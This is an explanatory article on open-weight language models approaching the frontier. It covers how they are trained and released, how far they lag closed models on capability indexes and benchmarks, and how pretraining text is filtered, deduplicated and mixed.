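# Open-weight language models near the frontier: how they get close, what access brings, and what release risks

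## What an open-weight model is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, change it and pass it on without involving the developer. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, send in text through an app or a programming interface (API) and get text back.

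The strongest open-weight language models now come close to the frontier, the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. Supporters and critics of open release both start from the fact that model files nobody can recall now have abilities that, about three months earlier, people could use only under a company's supervision.

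### Weights, tokens and training

A language model is a neural network, which is made of many layers of connected simple calculating units. The strength of each connection is called a weight (or parameter, which means nearly the same thing). The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

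Training uses the same prediction task. Software gives the model a stretch of real text, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned. People don't write these weights by hand and can't read them the way a programmer reads a program.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer turns raw text into a product. The developer first collects and cleans data, dropping duplicates and filtering out harmful material. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, teaches the model to predict text from a huge corpus. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.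 Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage with a smaller, higher-quality data mix. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant or an agent by training it on example answers and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and code, outputs that pass a program's checks.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it without paying to develop it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that fine-tuning a downloaded model to alter its outputs takes minimal cost and effort.

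### Training compute and mixture-of-experts models

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and they estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

In the rule C ≈ 6ND, C is the total training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, which gives the 6. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as the comparisons between tokens, which add up in long texts.

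Training a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens would take C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 2,900 years, and 20,000 of them would need 53 days. Running the finished model takes far less computation because it uses only the first two operations per weight, or about 810 billion for each token.

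Many of the largest open-weight models reduce these numbers with a mixture-of-experts design. Instead of the one big block in an ordinary network's layer, they have many smaller ones, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion (5%) for each token, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German explainer. N in the formula then counts only the active parameters. Trained on the same 15 trillion tokens (a round number chosen for the comparison, not Amazon's own figure), Ergo would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of the Llama model's training compute, even though it has nearly three times as many parameters.

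The computer still has to keep every expert available, because the next token may need different ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or a little more than half a byte per parameter. The file is far larger than any home computer's memory, even though it already stores the parameters at low precision. Although anyone may download the strongest open-weight models, not everyone can run them at home.

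### From closed to fully open

Developers can release a model to different degrees. The most closed option is to keep it for the company's own staff. A developer can open it further by offering a hosted product, and further again by offering an API that other firms can build on, sometimes with an option to fine-tune the model through the developer's own system. The next steps are to publish the weights under a restrictive licence, then under a permissive one. The most open option is to release the model together with its training data, code and documentation. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the important line at the point where the weights become public. Until then, the developer can still update its filters, cut off a customer, watch for suspicious use or shut the system down, but afterwards it can do none of this to copies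 that other people hold.

A model can launch as a hosted service and become open-weight later. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in October 2026 and, in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised the weights by 4 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, now treats hosting a model and releasing its weights as separate decisions. Under the policy that ChinaTechNews describes in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval for the hosted service does not cover the download.

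Most downloadable models are open-weight rather than open-source, though people often call them all "open source". In software, that term means that anyone can get the source code, change it and redistribute it. A model's weights are more like a finished program than its source code, because rebuilding the model requires the training data and code. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) classes Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight, and Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, which come with data and code, as open-source. Nvidia's Nemotron is in between because much of its data is public, but not all.

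Hardly any open-weight models count as open source under a strict definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of how the training data was assembled that is required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. Some fully open models do exist, such as one that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. The missing data matters a good deal for science, because outsiders need it to tell whether test questions were in a model's training data, but it matters much less for misuse, because people need only the weights to run a model and change its behaviour.

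### What the licences allow

DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, a short software licence that lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot AI started from the same text and has added conditions. The Kimi K2 licence, from July 2025, required only that very large products display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence keeps that requirement for any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. It also requires companies that sell access to language models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Amazon releases Ergo under its own licence, which KIberblick judges generous but not open source.

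These conditions are about money and credit, and large companies with lawyers will probably keep to them. Conditions against harmful use are weaker. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military users allegedly used its models anyway. A licence lets the developer sue, but only if it can find out who broke the terms and a court will act.

### Five properties of a downloadable model

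*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish models with public weights: broader access, greater customisability, local use, no way to withdraw the model, and no way to monitor its use. The list still holds, but the leading open-weight models have grown far larger since the paper was written in early 2024, which has changed how some of these properties work in practice.

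Access tends to be broader than the developer intends. A company can restrict downloads to researchers or adults, but it can hardly check who is asking, and one person who shares the weights undoes the restriction for everybody. Skill and money still limit access. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models run on a personal device while others need specialised hardware.

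Customisability covers fine-tuning, pruning (cutting out parts of the network) and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper machines). Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but only in the forms they choose. Users who have the weights face no such limit, and can therefore also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Local use means that a bank or clinic can adapt and run a model on its own computers without sending customer or patient records to the developer.

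A developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version and ask Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to take the old one down. This stops new downloads from the site, but people who already have the old version can keep it and share it peer to peer.

A developer that releases a model's weights may still keep some ability to monitor its use. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between running a model on a user's own machine, on a rented general-purpose server, and through a company that specialises in hosting models. The developer doesn't see what people do with the model in any of these settings by default, but a specialised host at least knows which models it is running, and the developer could arrange some monitoring with it. When a model takes up 1.56 terabytes, a larger share of its use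 presumably goes through such hosts, and Moonshot's licence gives the company contractual power over the large ones. This may help with monitoring ordinary customers, but it does little about a well-funded group that rents its own servers.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The debate over releasing model weights began before today's chatbots. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. In February 2023 Meta limited access in a different way, giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the files for anyone to download. Meta released its next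 version, Llama 2, publicly from the start.

In January 2025, DeepSeek publicly released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after testing how tampered versions performed. Releases in 2026 were more frequent and much larger: GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu in June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3 in August. Kimi K3 was almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4 and, as scaling01 wrote at the time, by far the largest open-weight model yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with much more post-training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, as promised.

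Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models today. In Raschka's comparison of 3 December 2026, which uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models with 337 points. Ergo, released two days earlier, is the best American open-weight model with 323. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, has 368. The order of the top two open-weight models depends on who sets the test. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65.4 to 58.6 on software tasks drawn from Amazon's own business, but loses by 74.2 to 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark. Ergo also beats GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open on both tests. Amazon's comparison doesn't include a DeepSeek model.

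## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the time since the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. On the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the first closed model to reach Kimi's 337 points was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. Raschka counts up to 3 December because no open-weight model had beaten Kimi by then.

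The lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. The average over all days is therefore usually longer than the lag on release days. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

The score gap on a single date is a different measure from the lag. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was 31 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic had released a far stronger model the next day, the score gap would have jumped but the lag would hardly have changed, because the lag is counted from the day a closed model first reached Kimi's score. If nobody released anything for six months, the score gap would stay at 31 points while the lag grew to nine months.

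### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Both measures need one scale for models released years apart. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) can't provide that scale for long, because once the best models all score close to 100%, the benchmark no longer separates them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that measuring all past models with the same benchmarks is a mistake.

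The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks from different years into one scale, according to Epoch's *Overview* of the index. Models can be compared even if they weren't all run on the same benchmarks. Suppose that older models were run on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and newer models on the medium one and a hard one. Epoch can use both groups' results on the medium benchmark to work out how much harder the hard benchmark is than the easy one, and how the newer models compare with the older ones. Educational testers use this idea, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar model to AI.

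Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, given by its ECI score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and a steeper slope makes the expected score change faster around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML only 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6 on both benchmarks. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 ≈ 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML, it is about 0.37, which gives 59%. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

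Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope jointly from all the scores, so nobody has to weight the benchmarks by hand. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" when the index launched. This measure, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

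Epoch AI recalculates all ECI scores as new results come in, so a model's score can change long after its release. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 134.84 in Epoch's October 2025 table and 140.60 in its May 2026 table.

### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has 151.60 points. The earliest closed model with at least that many is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. The lag is 153 days, or about five months. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, fell just short with 150.21 points, as did GPT-5, from August 2025, with 150.

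The lag of any one model is a rough number. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, its match would have been GPT-5 and the lag would have been 256 days. The uncertainty in its score is much larger than that. Epoch's confidence interval runs from 148.44, which is below GPT-5's score, to 159.28, which is above the score of every closed model in the table that was out by 20 April. Gemini 3 Pro's interval, from 150.79 to 161.36, covers nearly the same range. The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than these intervals suggest, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty moves both scores in the same direction.

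### Epoch's averages

Averaging over many days makes the result depend less on any one model. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months and the average score gap at about 7 points. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). An 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

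The four-month average depends on a generous rule. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Epoch tests this by resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating the scores. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch treats it as having caught up, so it can count as level with a closed model that beats it in 94% of them. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, as in the Kimi K2.6 example, the average rose to six months. On average, then, an open-weight model has plausibly caught up after roughly four months and probably caught up after six.

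The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the first average covers almost three years and the second only five months. Epoch also rescored many models between the two estimates.

### Why one model can have several lags

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still listed its May figure as the latest average for general capability, so the figures for newer models come from other sources. Mozilla gives a gap of five ECI points on 1 September 2026 and estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's data. It estimates that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Open-weight models' horizons double every 3.9 months, so they were gaining on this measure. Both sides have released newer models since then. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software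 engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 ECI points against 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot has followed Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro.

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag differ widely across three measures. scaling01 measured from the releases of the closed models scoring just above and just below it to its announcement in July. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, where Kimi K3 landed between GPT-5.3 Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March. (The ECI score of 155.5 was scaling01's own early estimate, with a 90% interval of about 154 to 158.) The lower number in each range is the lag as defined here, since it counts from the closed model that scored higher. Raschka's 95 days come from Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index and run to the day the weights came out.

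Most of the difference between the two indexes in scaling01's comparison comes from the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is especially good at coding. It led all models on WebDev Arena, where models build web pages. But on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed model that was then seven months old. Moonshot's comparison used 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agent skills and none tested long documents or advanced mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

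Open-weight models also trail by more on other narrow tests than on the general indexes. In September 2026, Epoch found them about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity. Tests of a particular job are a better guide than the overall lag to whether an open-weight model can replace a closed one for that job, because the overall lag averages over skills whose lags may differ by many months.

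A model's lag also doesn't measure its usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 were both three to four months behind at launch, but Cloutier and colleagues say no one used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### Public and private tests

Questions from a public benchmark may end up in a model's training data by accident. Developers can also train on similar tasks, or keep adjusting a model until its score goes up. All of this raises the score more than it raises the model's ability on new problems. Epoch AI thinks that developers of open-weight models do more of this tuning than developers of closed ones, and that its own lag estimates are therefore probably too short.

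An analysis from 2026, before Kimi K3 came out, compared how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on nine public benchmarks and on eight private ones, whose makers keep the questions to themselves. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, mostly 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months earlier. Across about 110 such measurements, open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. In both groups the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and grew afterwards.

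Tuning may not explain the whole difference. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's scores. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, which could have helped its closed models. Both problems would make the private lag look longer than it is, but they would have to be large to account for four months, so at least part of the difference is probably real.

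WeirdML, one of the private benchmarks, has an especially long record. Its tasks require a model to write machine-learning code for strange datasets, and the score is the best of five attempts in each run, averaged over 19 tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, from 2025, reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it, which Llama 3.1 405B did in July 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview then moved the closed frontier well ahead that September. DeepSeek-R1, its improved version from May 2025 and the Chinese models that followed did not catch up with the closed reasoning models, and eleven months after o1-preview no open-weight model had matched its advance. On the Progress Index, however, R1 trailed by only 130 days. These results are old and the set of tasks is small, but they show that a broad index and a private test can give very different results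 for the same model.

Open-weight models trailing closed ones by three to six months on public tests of general ability fits most of the evidence from 2026. The lag may be closer to eight months or more on unfamiliar work, which developers could not prepare their models for. That longer estimate predates Kimi K3, and the lag could have shrunk since.

### Long tasks and unreleased models

Open-weight models may also be further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as a closed model from four months earlier. On longer exercises, it only matched one from seven months earlier. One likely reason is that small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake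 37% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. The evidence for an extra delay on long tasks is mixed, though, because Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag also comes from tests with long tasks and is only slightly longer than Epoch's average of four months for all kinds of benchmark.

All these lags start from the day a closed model became public, but developers often have their best models before then. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. In April Anthropic gave it to selected organisations only, and the public first got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Ergo matched Fable 5 on the Progress Index with a lag of 175 days. Counting from February would add 105 days to that lag, if the version staff had then was already as strong as Fable 5.

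A lag gives the age of the closed models that open-weight ones have already matched, but people who worry about today's best closed model want to know when open-weight models will match that one. In July 2026 scaling01 extended the ECI trends and forecast that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. That forecast may well turn out to be too slow. By November Kimi K3.1 Pro had a higher score on the Progress Index than Fable 5, whose ECI is within about a point of scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. This doesn't settle whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has reached Mythos Preview's level, because the two indexes give different lags for Kimi K3.

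### When frontier performance fits on a home computer

The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, so someone with a single gaming computer has to wait until a much smaller one matches a closed model's score. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, is about the right size. Its 31 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at half a byte each, and the best gaming graphics cards have 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory.

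Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, people will be able to run a model as good as Claude Fable 5 on a gaming computer by about June 2027. Frontier models have changed a lot since Epoch measured this, so the date is only a guess.

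## Choosing the text for pretraining

Developers who have fewer chips than the leading closed labs can partly make up for this by training on better text. Researchers express the gain as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute a baseline method needs to reach the same performance. If better text alone lets a model match one trained on the baseline text with twice as much compute, the better text has a multiplier of 2.

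*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often treat their methods for choosing text as trade secrets. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from researchers who publish their methods and test them on fairly small models. They usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007.

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) gave these researchers a common baseline. It provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed training recipes for models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters, and 53 tests, so that teams can compete on their choice of data alone. The project's own filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this dataset, scored 64% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Meta's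 Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

Most of the web doesn't make it into such a dataset. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran DCLM's filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the pool and measured how much text was left:

| Filter | Share of text left |
|---|---|
| Stop-word filter alone | 50.4% |
| Repetition filter alone | 45.3% |
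| English filter alone | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (all three, plus similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

On the full pool, DCLM-Baseline keeps even less, about 1.6%. One likely reason is that a larger pool contains more duplicates.

### From web pages to usable text

A web page's HTML mixes the main text with menus, adverts and cookie notices. Common Crawl offers its own text-only version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus and too much other boilerplate. They extracted the text again from the HTML with a better tool, then trained two sets of small models that differed only in this step. The models trained on the newly extracted text did better. The team tested nearly every later choice in the same way, using more than 70 models of 1.7 billion parameters and about 80,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

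Next, the language filter uses a small classifier to estimate how likely a page is to be in English, and drops pages that score below a threshold. Other filters apply simple rules. The repetition filter removes pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases. The stop-word filter requires at least two occurrences of very common words such as "the", "of" and "with", which ordinary English prose contains but a list of product names may not.

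Such rules take little compute, but they can throw away a lot of good text. An older dataset called C4 excluded every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage, more than any other C4 rule did, but it also removed about 30% of the tokens. They looked for milder rules by comparing more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, between a better and a worse dataset. One of their three final rules removes a page only if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation. This rule removes about 10% of the tokens. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

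### Removing duplicates

The web is full of copies, from mirrored sites to licence texts and product descriptions. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so most pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash. The software splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes a set of short fingerprints from them. It does this in such a way that the chance of two documents having the same fingerprint equals their similarity, s, the share of their combined sequences that both contain. Penedo and colleagues used 112 fingerprints in 14 groups of eight and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints matched in at least one group. The probability of this is:

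P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

P is about 5% for two documents with half their sequences in common, 77% at a similarity of 0.75, and above 99.9% at 0.9. The method therefore catches near-copies and mostly leaves alone documents that only partly overlap.

Removing more duplicates doesn't always improve a model. After basic filtering, Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of the web. They first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest, which left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on this text were hardly better than models trained with the duplicates still in. Only about 10% of one 2013 snapshot had survived, and models trained on that text were worse than models trained on the text removed from the same snapshot. The surviving text had more adverts and more incoherent lists of keywords.

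A likely explanation is that good pages stay online for years and turn up in many snapshots. Deduplicating across snapshots, starting from the newest, removed these pages from the older snapshots and left pages that had soon disappeared from the web. Penedo and colleagues got better results by removing duplicates only within each snapshot. This may help partly by giving long-lived pages more weight, since they then appear many times in the training data. Deduplicating this way left 20 trillion tokens, which further rules reduced to 15 trillion in the final FineWeb dataset.

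### What a classifier counts as quality

Rules can detect a page of keywords, but they can't distinguish a good explanation of photosynthesis from a dull press release. DCLM does this with a classifier built with fastText, a simple tool. The classifier has a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. It averages these lists over a document and turns the average into a probability with one linear formula. It is fast enough to score trillions of tokens.

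The classifier learned from two sets of examples. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by AI models, and from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms. The other examples were ordinary web pages that had passed the RefinedWeb rules. DCLM scored every page by how much it resembled the good examples and kept the top 10%. (By Mohri and colleagues' figures, DCLM-Baseline has about 16% as much text as RefinedWeb, presumably because the chosen pages are longer than average.)

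In DCLM, "quality" means that a page reads like a clear answer to a question. The classifier cannot check whether the answer is true. DCLM chose this definition by trying several sets of good examples and comparing the benchmark scores of the resulting models. Its simple classifier beat more elaborate methods, including asking a language model to rate each page.

Penedo and colleagues defined quality as educational value. They had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 and told it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour very technical pages. They then trained a small model to predict these ratings and ran it on all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 H100 hours. The pages that scored at least 3 make up FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens. Training models on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%,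 and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text on education, history and politics than FineWeb and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it predict Wikipedia, academic papers and code better, but Reddit posts and ordinary web pages worse. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also responds to style. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia reversed the classifier's decision on about 7% of them. Developers can use the same kind of classifier to remove dangerous knowledge instead of poor writing.

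### Mixing domains

Besides filtering out documents, a developer has to decide how often the model sees each kind of text, which is called mixing. Researchers call the kinds domains. A domain may be a source (such as Wikipedia or GitHub), a topic, or a cluster of similar documents that software has grouped. Trying every mixture at full scale would take far too much compute, so most methods train small models and use the results to estimate the best mixture.

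RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and uses the mixture with the best prediction for the large model. Data Mixing Laws works in a similar way but assumes a particular formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given kind of text:

loss = c + k·exp(t₁w₁ + t₂w₂ + …)

The w's are the domains' shares of the text, and c, k and the t's are estimated from small training runs. Because of the exponential, each equal increase in a helpful domain's share lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose that t is −5 for the effect of code on the loss for code, and leave the other domains aside. Raising the share of code from 0 to 10% would then cut the part of the loss above c by 39%, and going from 10% to 20% would cut what was left of that part by another 39%.

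DoReMi compares a small model with a reference model of the same kind and gives more weight to the domains where the small model is furthest behind. It averages these weights over the small model's training and uses the averages to train the large model. Aioli adjusts the mixture during the real training run, without a separate small model. It varies the domains' shares for short stretches, estimates which domains are helping most at that point, and updates the shares accordingly.

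Xu and colleagues find only limited evidence that a mixture chosen on small models stays the best one for large models. RegMix's ranking of mixtures was stable across the model sizes tested, but another method, AutoScale, assumes that the best mixture changes with the number of training tokens. No way of dividing text into domains works best in general. If all web pages form one domain, for example, changing its share raises or lowers the amount of recipes and spam together.

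Adding respected sources doesn't always help either. In the DCLM experiments, adding material such as Wikipedia and scientific papers improved weaker web datasets but made DCLM-Baseline slightly worse, perhaps because filtering had already selected web pages that provided the same benefit.

Strict filtering can also leave a dataset too uniform. *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of documents by roughly how many different directions they would push a model's weights in, then selects documents for both this score and educational quality. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, this method beat random selection by 1.5 points on DCLM and 1.4 on FineWeb. It beat selection for quality alone by 1.0 and 1.9 points, respectively. On FineWeb, selecting for quality alone therefore did about half a point worse than selecting at random.

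### Removing test questions

To remove leaked benchmark questions, developers search the training text for long word sequences that also occur in the test and delete the matches. The effect on scores can be small. In DCLM, removing pages that overlapped with MMLU didn't lower the model's MMLU score.

This search misses rewritten questions. Nemotron-CC, a web dataset from Nvidia, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion come from web pages that a language model has rephrased. A test question rephrased this way would no longer match the original word for word. As language models write or rewrite more of the training text, finding no matches is weaker evidence that the text contains no test questions.

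### Ranking pages by their similarity to benchmarks

DCLM's researchers used benchmark scores to choose their definition of quality, so they were indirectly selecting text that improves those scores. Researchers at Apple made this targeting explicit in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), keeps the pages that most resemble benchmark questions.

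BETR begins with a random sample of 10 million web documents and more than 14,000 questions from the benchmarks' training sets, which are separate from the test questions. An embedding model turns each document and question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. BETR then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank. To reach the top 10%, a document has to be among the 200 or so closest to at least one question. Even the top documents are only moderately similar to the questions, so BETR finds related text rather than copies.

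Embedding billions of documents would take too much compute, so the researchers train a fastText classifier on the sample to tell the top 10% from the rest. They then run it on the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring documents until these make up 10% of the tokens.

The ranking step matters a good deal. One alternative skipped it and trained a classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages directly. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, but the resulting model averaged 59.7% on the benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for BETR. Telling a benchmark question from a web page is easy and reveals little about which web pages are useful. Scoring documents by their average similarity to all the questions also did worse than using their best rank (58.2% against 62.2%). A page about volcanoes, for example, may be very relevant to one question and irrelevant to the other 14,000.

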